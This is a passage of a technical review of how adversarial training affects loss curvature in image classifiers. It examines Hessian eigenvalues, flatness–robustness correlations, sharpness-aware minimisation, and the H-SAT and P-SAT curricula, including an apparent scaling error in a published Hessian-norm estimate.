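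With a limit on each pixel, the worst-case image for a linear model always lies at a corner of the permitted box. It stays there until a weight changes sign, then jumps to another corner. In the example, the slope along $(0, 1)$ jumps from $-0.19$ to $0.19$ at the current weights. A frozen Hessian is exact on either side of the jump but misses the jump. The CIFAR-10 experiments limit each pixel separately, so their frozen eigenvalues may understate how sharply the adversarial loss rises over a realistic step.

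### Proofs for simpler models

The appendix to *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* proves for logistic regression that curvature in the weights grows with the attack budget $\epsilon$. The proof fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, so the attack lowers every correct score by $\epsilon$. If the model still classifies every attacked image correctly, a larger budget brings the scores closer to the decision boundary, where the confidence term in the Hessian is larger. The proof treats $\epsilon$ as a constant when differentiating, so it leaves out how the attack changes with the weights.

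Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, account for how the attack changes with the weights. They use a Euclidean attack budget $\epsilon$ and assume that the gradient is zero for each training example separately. All the curvature then comes from the change in the attack. When every attack uses its full budget, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian is $\epsilon / (2\|w\|)$, which is proportional to the budget if $\|w\|$ is fixed.

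The proof's assumption is very strong. In the formula above, an example's gradient vanishes only if $x^*$ is zero, so the attack must erase the image completely. Every image would have to point along the weight vector and have a length exactly equal to the attack budget. The proof identifies a real source of sharpness, but actual training sets don't meet its conditions.

The measurements nevertheless agreed with its prediction. Yamada and colleagues trained logistic regression to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and the three largest Hessian eigenvalues grew almost in proportion to the attack budget, while the length of the weight vector changed little. Random noise of the same size hardly sharpened the loss, so the attack's direction matters, not just its size. The sharper loss did no visible harm on this easy task. At a Euclidean budget of 1, accuracy under attack was 99.5 percent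 on training images and 99.6 percent on test images.

For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, one study plotted the adversarial loss along random directions instead of computing eigenvalues. The curves were sharper for larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack grew from 12 percentage points at a budget of 4 to 22 at a budget of 16. But a larger budget also makes the task harder, so sharpness may not be the cause of the wider gap.

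Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, analysed deeper networks under the assumption that an attack doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. The class score is then linear in the image. They also let the attack follow the raw gradient with no budget. With two classes, their formulas for an example's effect on training contain the factor $e^A$, where

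$$A = \beta\, p(1-p)\, \|\nabla_x z\|^2.$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the attack, $p$ the predicted probability and $z$ the raw score. If $\beta = 1$ and the score's gradient has norm 4, the factor is about 55 for an example at $p = 0.5$, but only 2.1 at $p = 0.95$. A few uncertain examples whose scores have large gradients can therefore dominate the weight updates and push the weights back and forth.

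In tests on handwritten digits, such examples did have the largest effect, and the average update resembled theirs. But the exponential growth depends on an attack without a budget. Standard attacks normalise each step, which the researchers' analysis predicts will reduce the imbalance. The most influential examples then have steep scores, and the model is neither very confident nor completely undecided about them. Researchers who score difficulty by average loss also attribute robust overfitting to hard examples.

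The same paper argues that adversarial training strengthens the influence of the parameter Hessian, because a term in the loss grows with the square of each pixel's change. The researchers acknowledge that they don't prove the largest eigenvalue rises. In the first layer, the frozen curvature for the weights attached to a pixel depends on the square of the attacked pixel's value, not only on the change. An attack that darkens a bright pixel can therefore lower this curvature, as in the two-weight example, where the curvature along the weights fell from 0.197 to 0.059. Their experiment is more convincing. In two networks trained on handwritten digits, a weight change of a given size altered the gradient much more on adversarial examples than on clean ones.

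### Curvature after the learning rate falls

Sharpness also changes during adversarial training. Xu and Zhang (2024) tracked it from epoch to epoch in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, which they have since revised. They wanted to explain robust overfitting, which often begins shortly after a cut in the learning rate $\eta$, the step size of gradient descent.

Their explanation starts from the limit on stable steps. Most adversarial training uses momentum, which carries over a fraction $\kappa$ of the previous update. Near a minimum, the distance $d_t$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ follows

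$$d_{t+1} = (1 + \kappa - \eta\lambda)\,d_t - \kappa\,d_{t-1}.$$

At the edge of stability the distance flips sign at each step without shrinking, so $d_{t+1} = -d_t = d_{t-1}$. Solving for the eigenvalue gives the cap

$$\lambda < \frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}.$$

Without momentum, the cap on sharpness is $2/\eta$. With the usual momentum of 0.9, it is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharp regions, and each tenfold cut in the rate lets training enter regions up to ten times as sharp.

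Xu and Zhang adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. They estimated the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues with power iteration, holding the adversarial examples fixed. The eigenvalues stayed small until the first cut, then rose about fourfold by epoch 150 and kept rising. Test error under attack dropped right after the first cut, then climbed while training error kept falling.

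The cap can explain why the eigenvalues were small at first but not why they rose later. An ordinary network trained on the same schedule also became sharper after the first cut, but its eigenvalues fell almost to zero after the second, when the cap was highest. Xu and Zhang argue that fitting adversarial examples requires high curvature. They approximate the adversarial loss by the clean loss plus $\epsilon$ times the size of the input gradient. Differentiating this twice with respect to the weights gives an extra positive term, which arises because the attack changes as the weights change.

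This argument doesn't fit their measurements well. They froze the attacked images, so the measured Hessian doesn't include the movement. They also limited the change to each pixel, and under that limit the additional term in their formula is zero unless some component of the input gradient is exactly zero. A simpler explanation of the contrast with ordinary training is that adversarially trained networks are less confident on attacked images.

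To connect curvature with overfitting, Xu and Zhang derive a bound on the adversarial loss on new data. One part of the bound measures how much the random variation of the weights raises the loss. Each eigenvector contributes half of

$$\lambda\sigma^2 = \frac{\eta\,\gamma}{(1-\kappa)\left(2 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{1+\kappa}\right)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weights along it and $\gamma$ the variance of the gradient from batch to batch. Cutting $\eta$ tenfold makes this quantity drop sharply, which matches the sudden improvement in test error. It then grows as $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ rise, which matches the later decline.

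However, the eigenvalue on the left largely cancels out. Sharper directions contribute more per unit of variance, but the weights vary less along them. On the right, $\lambda$ has little effect unless it approaches the cap. A rise from 1 to 4 percent of the cap increases the quantity by 3 percent, while a rise from 10 to 40 percent increases it by half. Over the same 50 epochs, the gradient variance doubled, which by itself doubles the quantity. By this formula, gradient noise may contribute more to robust overfitting than curvature does.

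Xu and Zhang also tested adversarial weight perturbation, which trains against small worst-case changes to the weights as well as the images. It limited both the eigenvalues and the gradient noise and reduced overfitting, though training loss stayed high. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because the method targets sharpness directly. But noise fell along with curvature, so the result doesn't show which of them matters for overfitting.

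### Flatter in the image, sharper in the weights

Adversarial training thus appears to flatten the loss in input space and sharpen it in parameter space. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues both measured much lower input curvature after adversarial training. The eigenvalues from *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* and from Xu and Zhang support the sharpening in parameter space, as do the logistic regression results and ResNet-18 plots of Yamada and colleagues. The parameter Hessians of Yao and colleagues are evidence against it.

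That disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Yao and colleagues seem to have measured the clean loss, which can be flat even when the adversarial loss is sharp, and they ran only ten epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Xu and Zhang measured the adversarial loss over 200 epochs and found the greatest sharpness near the end.

The two halves don't contradict each other either, because one concerns derivatives with respect to the image and the other concerns derivatives with respect to the weights. In the linear model, smaller weights can cause both. They make the score less sensitive to the image, but they also increase the curvature that the attack adds in the weights by moving when the weights change. This added curvature is $q\epsilon/\|w\|$, and it grows as the weights shrink because a change of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one.

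This is partly the rescaling problem. If we measure each change as a fraction of the weight vector's length, the term becomes $q\epsilon\|w\|$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, halving the weights in the two-weight example raises the raw term from 0.19 to 0.44 but lowers the adjusted term from 0.19 to 0.11. So if adversarial training also shrinks the weights, the raw eigenvalues reported for deep networks could exaggerate the sharpening.

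Yamada and colleagues avoid this problem in their ResNet-18 plots by scaling each step to the size of the weights it changes. They also recompute the worst-case perturbation at each point, so the plots include the effect of its changing with the weights, which a Hessian computed with the perturbation held fixed leaves out. These plots are therefore the best evidence that adversarial training sharpens the loss in the weights of a deep network. But they show the loss along random directions, so they reflect average curvature, which is closer to the trace than to the spectral norm.

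## Comparisons across trained models: does low curvature go with robustness and accuracy?

Most of the experiments so far compared a handful of networks at a time. Other researchers have trained dozens or hundreds, measured the sharpness of each, and calculated how strongly sharpness correlates with robustness or ordinary accuracy. All of these researchers measured sharpness in parameter space.

### What a correlation can show

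A high correlation makes sharpness a useful predictor for networks from the same mix of training settings, but it doesn't show that flatness makes a network better, because one setting can affect both sharpness and performance. For example, a large learning rate keeps the top eigenvalue low, but it also makes small-batch updates noisier, and that noise may itself improve accuracy. Early stopping and regularisation (anything that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely) can also affect both.

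Pooling networks can also mislead. If half of a collection has overfitted and the overfitted networks are sharper, sharpness will correlate with error across the whole collection even if it can't rank the networks within either half. A useful check is to vary sharpness through several settings. If flatness itself matters, the outcome should improve whichever setting produced the flatness.

### Flatness of the adversarial loss

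Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared adversarially trained networks by how much the adversarial loss $L_\epsilon$ rises when the weights $\theta$ change by $\nu$:

$$F_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[L_\epsilon(\theta + \nu)\right] - L_\epsilon(\theta), \qquad F_{\text{worst}} = \max_\nu L_\epsilon(\theta + \nu) - L_\epsilon(\theta).$$

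In both measures, the change to each layer is at most a fraction $\xi$ of the length of that layer's weight vector. They call the measures average-case and worst-case flatness, although a lower value means a flatter loss. For the average case, they drew ten random changes with $\xi = 0.5$. For the worst case, they searched for the most harmful change with $\xi$ at 0.003 or less. They attacked the images again after changing the weights, so the measures include how the adversarial examples change with the weights, which a Hessian computed on fixed examples leaves out.

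For small changes near a minimum, the two measures would reflect the Hessian's trace and top eigenvalue, as with adaptive sharpness. But a change of half the norm of a layer's weights is far too large for a quadratic approximation, so the average-case value is not a Hessian statistic in practice.

The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8, in about 70 settings. Their main comparison covers 19 methods, including ordinary adversarial training, extra unlabelled images, stronger data augmentation, random label noise and different activation functions. By default, they trained without early stopping.

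Average-case flatness and adversarial loss, both measured on test images, were strongly correlated. The Pearson coefficient, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was 0.85. The Spearman coefficient, which compares only the rankings, was 0.87. Networks whose adversarial loss rose little under random weight changes tended to have a low adversarial loss on new images.

Worst-case flatness gave a Pearson coefficient of only 0.54. It is also a noisy measure, because the baseline's value fell from 6.5 to 5.1 when the researchers retrained it. Average-case flatness of the clean loss gave 0.27, so measuring only the clean loss would have shown only a weak correlation.

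Stutz and colleagues also computed the top eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian on the clean loss for nine of the networks. Doubling the weights of the baseline's convolutional layers cut the eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936, while robustness stayed the same. They concluded that the top eigenvalue doesn't track robustness well. In their figures, its rank correlation with the error rate under AutoAttack is about 0.58 across the nine networks, which could be due to chance with so few networks.

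A method can also be flat by the average-case measure but sharp by the top eigenvalue. Entropy-SGD, a training method designed to find flat regions, had the lowest average-case value of the 19 methods, but its top eigenvalue was 5,773, almost three times the baseline's. Within a single training run, however, the top eigenvalue rose together with robust overfitting.

### Ordinary accuracy and the top eigenvalue

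Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested whether the top eigenvalue is related to clean test accuracy under ordinary training. They varied the eigenvalue in several ways and trained every network to 99 percent training accuracy, so that differences in fit could not explain the results. Most of the networks were VGG-11s, a plain convolutional design, trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation.

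With batches of 100 images, a larger learning rate lowered the top eigenvalue and raised test accuracy, as the flatness idea predicts. With batches of 5,000, a larger learning rate $\eta$ again lowered the eigenvalue, which stayed close to $2/\eta$, but accuracy stopped improving beyond some point. Some small-batch and large-batch networks had similar eigenvalues but clearly different accuracy, so the eigenvalue's absolute level did not explain the difference in accuracy either.

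The second test raised the batch size and the learning rate together. Accuracy depended on their ratio and hardly changed, while the eigenvalue fell.

The third used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima. At each update, SAM first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there,

$$\nabla L\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}\right),$$

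and then uses that gradient to update the original weights. With small batches, a larger $\rho$ lowered the eigenvalue and improved accuracy. With large batches, it still lowered the eigenvalue, but accuracy stayed the same or fell. In networks with batch normalisation, SAM did help at both batch sizes, though the researchers ran that test only once.

The fourth case was dropout, which switches off random units during training. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, dropping up to 20 percent of the units improved accuracy slightly. Higher rates kept lowering the eigenvalue but reduced accuracy.

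Batch normalisation left the top eigenvalue nearly unchanged at most learning rates, yet it raised accuracy at large learning rates and lowered it at small ones. These results make it hard to defend the claim that the top eigenvalue causally explains accuracy, since the relation between the two depends on what changed the eigenvalue. Kaur and colleagues point out that their results may not apply to other measures, such as the trace.

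### Larger models and adjusted measures

A measure that rescaling doesn't affect might still predict generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two hypotheses about one such measure, adaptive sharpness. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with test error. The weak one is only that the flattest models generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too.

Neither expectation held. The study covered the 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet and 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. Nearly all the CLIP versions had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness didn't predict which of them had the lowest ImageNet error, and the flatter ones made more errors on sketches, artistic renditions and unusually hard photographs.

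The learning rate probably explains this reversal. A larger rate during fine-tuning gave flatter models, but it also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset. A large learning rate often helps when a ResNet is trained from scratch, so flatness can look beneficial in that setting even though it looks harmful when CLIP is fine-tuned.

They also measured 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with identical settings except for the random seed. They used Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of model pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The coefficient never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from about 45 to 95 percent.

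To test whether large datasets or incomplete training were to blame, the researchers trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1 percent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation coefficient was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the class scores. For the transformers, it reached −0.68 without normalisation.

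A linear model in which each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the product of two weights suggests why no single measure works everywhere. With a suitable adjustment for scale, average-case sharpness is the sum of the $|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. The coefficients $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ give 1 and 1, while $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ give 2 and 0.5, so the first solution is flatter on average and the second is flatter in the worst case. The average-case measure favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients, which is right only if the true relationship has few, so the better measure depends on the data.

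### Newer measures

*Rényi Sharpness* proposes that the unevenness of the eigenvalues matters more than their size. For one layer's parameter Hessian, let $p_i$ be the $i$th eigenvalue divided by the trace. The measure is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \sum_i p_i^\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the largest eigenvalues get. It is zero, its maximum, if only one eigenvalue is nonzero, and $-\log n$ if $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. A layer with a single eigenvalue of 0.01 therefore counts as sharper than one with ten eigenvalues of 100. Whatever this measure captures, it isn't how fast the loss rises.

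The researchers varied the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay of ResNets and vision transformers trained on small image datasets. Their measure had a higher rank correlation with the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) than the trace, adaptive sharpness and several other measures. However, they tried several values of $\alpha$ and plotted the one with the highest correlation, which makes the result look better than if they had chosen $\alpha$ in advance. They also tuned the step size of some of the other measures. Their rule for choosing $\alpha$ from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution agreed with the best value in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, but a fair test would apply the rule to new networks.

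In June 2026, Cheng and colleagues asked whether sharpness predicts the generalisation gap better when combined with a measure of complexity. They looked at pairs of networks in which one was both flatter and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network had the larger gap. The table shows these contradiction rates, in percent, for ResNet-18s without batch normalisation and for a pool of four architectures. Guessing would give about 50 percent. All the sharpness measures adjust for weight size.

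| Sharpness measure | ResNet-18, weight norm | ResNet-18, function norm | Four architectures, weight norm | Four architectures, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 49.5 | 4.1 | 65.6 | 4.1 |
| Top eigenvalue | 33.0 | 3.9 | 62.3 | 4.1 |
| Trace, large step | 3.4 | 1.5 | 29.9 | 2.1 |
| Top eigenvalue, large step | 6.0 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 1.7 |

The large-step versions replace the Hessian with actual changes in loss, using a step of 0.5 relative to the weights. Combined with the weight norm, they did far better than the Hessian statistics. This fits the robustness results of Stutz and colleagues, whose best measure also used large random changes and did better than the curvature exactly at the trained weights.

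The function norm measures the size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of images. The choice of sharpness measure to pair with it hardly mattered, which suggests that the function norm accounted for most of the pairs' success. It may succeed partly because it reflects the network's confidence. If a network fits its training data, doubling every score leaves its accuracy unchanged but doubles the function norm and roughly doubles the loss on test images that it gets confidently wrong. The generalisation gap then grows although the network makes no new mistakes. Even the best pairs did poorly on a WideResNet without batch normalisation, with contradiction rates of 28 to 32 percent.

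### Training for flatness

SAM looks for flat minima and often improves accuracy, but it is hard to separate the effect of curvature from that of the gradient, as with the penalties on input curvature. To first order, moving uphill by $\rho$ adds $\rho$ times the size of the gradient to the loss, and curvature enters only at second order.

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derived a limit on the top eigenvalue at minima where SAM is stable:

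$$\lambda_{\max} \le \left(\frac{b\,\Gamma}{2\rho\eta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $b$ is the batch size and $\Gamma$ is a bound on the size of the gradient. Doubling $\rho$ lowers the limit by about a fifth, and doubling the learning rate lowers it by more than a third. The proof assumes a squared loss and weights close to a minimum that fits every training example.

They also trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100 with five batch sizes, five learning rates and a range of values for $\rho$. A larger $\rho$ generally lowered the top eigenvalue. But when $\rho$ became too large, test accuracy could fall even as the loss became flatter, as with heavy dropout.

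SAM also requires a choice of how to measure the distance $\rho$. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, compared Euclidean distance with a limit on the spectral norm of the change to each weight matrix. This norm, which is separate from the Hessian's spectral norm, limits how much the change can alter a layer's output for an input of a given size. They paired both versions with standard optimisers and with Muon, which uses the same matrix geometry for its updates. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

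| Network and optimiser | No SAM | Euclidean SAM | Spectral SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 74.3 | 79.2 | 78.7 |
| Vision transformer, Muon | 75.0 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-50, SGD with weight decay | 77.4 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-50, Muon | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.6 |

Spectral SAM did better than the other version with Muon but worse with the standard optimisers. The best geometry therefore depended on the optimiser, and Zhong and colleagues leave open why. Their ImageNet experiments measured ordinary accuracy and accuracy on artistic renditions, but not resistance to adversarial attacks.

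### How much of the robustness correlation remains

The rescaling objection doesn't affect the correlation of 0.85, because Stutz and colleagues scaled every weight change to the layer it altered. Their baseline had an average-case value of 1.21, and its two rescaled copies had values of 1.27 and 1.36. They attribute the differences to random sampling.

A bigger problem is that overconfidence alone can produce a correlation between the adversarial loss on test images and its average rise under weight changes. When a network's scores are large, multiplying all of them by a constant multiplies both quantities by about that constant, without changing any decision. For example, label smoothing, which trains a network to give less confident answers, lowered the adversarial loss from 3.91 to 2.12 and its average rise from 1.21 to 0.65, but the error rate under AutoAttack fell only from 62.8 to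 61.2 percent.

Error rates avoid this problem, and the correlation with them is weaker but still substantial. Across the 19 methods in the main comparison, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.72 between the average-case value and AutoAttack error. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the difference between two groups. The ten most robust networks have average-case values from 0.28 to 0.57, and the other nine have values from 0.65 to 1.71. The rank correlation is about 0.07 within the first group and about −0.4 within the second. These two figures are rough because the groups are small, but flatness clearly separates the groups better than it ranks the networks inside them.

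The groups differ mainly in how much they overfitted. Their average error rates were 55.4 and 60.7 percent at the end of training, but 54.4 and 54.7 percent at each network's best checkpoint. Flatness could still matter, because early stopping also gave flatter networks, and overfitting might raise error by sharpening the loss.

Stutz and colleagues also measured eight early-stopped networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. As a group, these were flatter and more robust than the networks they had trained themselves. Within the group, though, sharper networks tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between average-case sharpness and AutoAttack error. The most robust of the eight was also the sharpest. The networks differ in architecture and training data, so this is weak evidence that sharpness helps, but it gives no support to the idea that flatness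 matters beyond overfitting.

Training directly for flatness gave mixed results. Adversarial weight perturbation, which works much like SAM on the adversarial loss, lowered the baseline's error from 62.8 to 54.3 percent. Early stopping alone lowered it to 54.6 percent, and the two together lowered it to 53.6 percent. With only 1,000 test images, a one-point difference is too small to be sure of. Entropy-SGD, which gave the flattest network of the 19 by the average-case measure, had a 56.9 percent error even with early stopping, more than two points worse than the early-stopped baseline.

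## A training method that ranks adversarial examples by Hessian norm

The comparisons across trained models treat curvature as a property of a whole network, while the claim that curvature makes a single adversarial example hard comes from a study published in two versions. Adversarial training greatly reduces accuracy on clean images, and with a large perturbation budget it can produce a network that gives every image the same label. To fix both problems, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) proposed stopping attacks early at the start of training and letting them grow stronger later, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*. The 2021 version, *SAT*, presents the method as a way to smooth the loss and uses the Hessian spectral norm as one of two difficulty scores.

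### Training from easy to hard

Curriculum learning means training on easy examples first and adding harder ones over time. In a talk on *SAT*, Sitawarin and colleagues compared it to a technique for minimising bumpy functions. The technique is to minimise a smoothed version of the function first, then gradually restore the bumps while following the minimum. The aim is to reach a better minimum than a direct search would find.

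Curriculum learning works, but not always, according to *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020). In the image classification experiments of *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), curricula were no better than standard training over 17,600 steps. With only 1,760 or 352 steps, starting with easy examples helped, but starting with hard ones did not. Curricula also helped when some of the training labels were wrong. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) compared three basic curricula on 33 combinations of task and difficulty measure, at three training budgets, with ten runs per condition. None of the three was best in every case, and their ranking changed with the budget.

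Inamdar and Anderson (2026) point out in *Level Up* that difficulty scores fixed before training are indirect and don't adapt to the model, while scores based on the current model's gradients take a lot of extra computation. The Hessian norm in *SAT* is of the second kind, since it depends on the current weights.

Adversarial training makes it easy to vary the difficulty of examples because the trainer controls the attack. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) increased the difficulty by raising the number of PGD steps during training. Sitawarin and colleagues interpreted its results as showing that the curriculum was not effective without other techniques.

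*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) partly supports the suspicion behind *SAT* that training starts with adversarial examples that are too hard. It measured difficulty by gradient size and found that adversarial training increases the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones, and that the hard examples harm generalisation. But the networks memorised those examples late in training, after the learning rate fell, so a curriculum that has ended by then can only help indirectly.

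### A limit on difficulty

*SAT* adds a constraint to the attacker's problem. Let $\psi$ be a difficulty score and $\lambda$ the highest difficulty allowed at the current stage of training. The loss for one image becomes

$$\ell_{\psi,\epsilon}(x, \lambda) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \psi(x+\delta) \le \lambda.$$

The attacker still looks for the worst image within the budget, but only among images that are easy enough. As $\lambda$ rises, this constraint loosens, and when $\lambda$ reaches its maximum, the expression becomes the ordinary adversarial loss. The curriculum therefore changes how training proceeds but not its final objective.

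Several earlier methods fit this formula with a different $\psi$. If $\psi$ is the size of the perturbation, the curriculum is a perturbation budget that grows over time. DAT, a 2019 method used as a baseline in the experiments, sets $\psi$ to a score for how close the attack is to convergence.

For H-SAT, $\psi$ is the spectral norm of the parameter Hessian for one image. It is computed with the attacked image held fixed, which Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. They justify scoring each image separately by the fact that the norm of the average Hessian cannot exceed the average of the norms. But the norm of the average can be far lower, so H-SAT may hold back images that do not sharpen the training loss.

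### H-SAT step by step

A fixed limit on the norm would be awkward, because estimates of it vary greatly between models and datasets. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the batch that the attack may move. For each batch of 128 images, H-SAT works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around each image.
2. Estimate the Hessian norm at each image's current position and rank the images.
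3. Take one PGD step on the fraction $\lambda$ with the smallest norms and leave the others where they are.
4. Repeat the ranking and the step until the attack ends (ten steps on CIFAR-10), then update the weights on the whole batch.

Suppose a batch has four images with norms of 2, 5, 9 and 20, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. H-SAT moves the first two images, which have the smallest norms. If their norms rise to 6 and 12, the two smallest norms are 6 and 9, so the next step moves the first and third images. An image that H-SAT does not move at one step may move at a later one. It is still used in the weight update, but in a less adversarial form.

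H-SAT ranks images relative to the others in their batch, so it holds back the same share of every batch, even if all the images in it are easy. The method reduces to ordinary training at $\lambda = 0$, where it perturbs no images, and to plain adversarial training at $\lambda = 1$.

The schedule for $\lambda$ matters a great deal. On handwritten digits, $\lambda$ rose by a third at epochs 30, 45 and 60 out of 70, and the smaller CIFAR network used a similar schedule with increases at epochs 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. Sitawarin and colleagues also used a linear schedule for H-SAT, in which $\lambda$ began at 0.8 and reached 1 by epoch 30, so H-SAT never holds back more than a fifth of the batch and the last 70 epochs are plain adversarial training. This curriculum ends ten epochs before the first learning-rate cut, so it cannot limit the memorising that follows such cuts.

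### P-SAT and the probability gap

The rival score needs no derivatives. Let $f_j$ be the probability that the network gives to class $j$, and $y$ the correct class. P-SAT uses the gap

$$\psi_P(x) = \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x) - f_y(x).$$

The probability gap is near $-1$ when the network is confidently right, 0 on the decision boundary and near 1 when the network is confidently wrong. PGD already computes the probabilities needed to find it. P-SAT stops attacking an image as soon as its gap exceeds $\lambda$, which rises from 0 to 1 during training.

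With two classes, the condition $\psi_P \le \lambda$ means that the correct class keeps a probability of at least $(1-\lambda)/2$. This puts a ceiling on the loss:

| $\lambda$ | Lowest probability of the correct class | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 2/3 | 0.17 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

With two classes, P-SAT measures difficulty by the loss itself. Sitawarin and colleagues prove that stopping the attack when the loss reaches the ceiling solves the constrained problem if PGD finds the maximum. With more classes, the ceiling depends on the other classes' probabilities and changes as the attack alters the image, so early stopping is only a heuristic.

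The two methods also differ at their starting point, $\lambda = 0$, where H-SAT attacks no images and P-SAT attacks every correctly classified image until it reaches the decision boundary. P-SAT does not attack images that the network already misclassifies. It therefore changes easy images more than hard ones, and on average it runs slightly faster than plain adversarial training because many attacks end early.

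### The estimate of the norm

H-SAT needs a norm for every image at every PGD step, and power iteration would take far too long. Sitawarin and colleagues replace it with an estimate based on the loss at slightly shifted weights. Let $G$ be the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, $u$ the unit vector along that gradient, and $\alpha$ a small distance. They print a lower and an upper estimate:

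$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\max\{\ell(\theta+\alpha u)-\alpha G,\ \ell(\theta-\alpha u)+\alpha G\}-\ell(\theta),$$

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\{\ell(\theta+\alpha u)+\alpha G\}-\ell(\theta).$$

The idea behind the lower estimate is sound. Moving a distance $\alpha$ along the gradient raises the loss by $\alpha G$ from the slope and by $\tfrac12\alpha^2 u^\top H u$ from the curvature. Subtracting the slope part and dividing by $\alpha^2$ gives half the curvature along $u$. This is a reasonable stand-in for half the norm if the gradient points roughly along the top eigenvector, which it doesn't always do. In the two-weight network at $(1, 1)$, the curvature along the gradient is 0.12, while the norm is 0.27.

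As printed, though, the formulas divide by $\alpha$ where they should divide by $\alpha^2$, and they subtract $\ell(\theta)$ outside the division. A simple loss shows how much this matters. The calculation is not in the paper. Take $\ell(t) = 1 + t + 1.5t^2$ at $t = 0$, where the gradient is 1 and half the curvature is 1.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, which is 1 percent of the gradient norm, as Sitawarin and colleagues recommend, the estimates are:

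| Version of the formula | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 99.0 | 101.0 |
| Loss subtracted before dividing | 0.015 | 2.015 |
| Also divided by $\alpha^2$ | 1.5 | 201.5 |

The printed lower estimate is 99 times the loss plus a tiny curvature term. If the code followed the formula with the same $\alpha$ for a whole batch, the ranking would largely follow the loss. For example, an image with a loss of 0.5 and a curvature of 1,000 along the gradient would score 54.5, while one with a loss of 1 and no curvature would score 99. H-SAT would hold back the image without curvature first. This would make H-SAT a loss-based curriculum, much closer to P-SAT than its name suggests.

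Even with correct scaling, the upper estimate adds the gradient a second time where the lower estimate removes it, so the gradient far outweighs the curvature. This wouldn't affect the ranking if $\alpha$ were set separately for each image, at exactly 1 percent of that image's gradient norm, because the extra term would then be 200 for every image.

But in H-SAT, Sitawarin and colleagues use the average gradient of a group of 32 images for every image in the group, because computing a separate gradient for each would mean processing the images one at a time. The estimate therefore measures curvature along a shared direction, which may not be the direction in which a given image's loss curves most.

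The shared gradient can also make the subtraction inaccurate. In the example, suppose the group's gradient has a norm of 0.5, while this image's slope along it is 1. If the formula subtracts the group's norm, half the slope remains, and even the correctly scaled lower estimate rises from 1.5 to 51.5. Images would then rank high because their slope differs from the group's average, regardless of their curvature.

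Sitawarin and colleagues report two checks that found the lower estimate to be within 15 percent of the true value. The printed formula could be that accurate only by accident, so the code may well have used a correct version, with the error only in the write-up. However, the same formula appears in both the main text and the appendix. The code could settle the question, but Sitawarin's list of publications links to code for nine other papers and not for this one.

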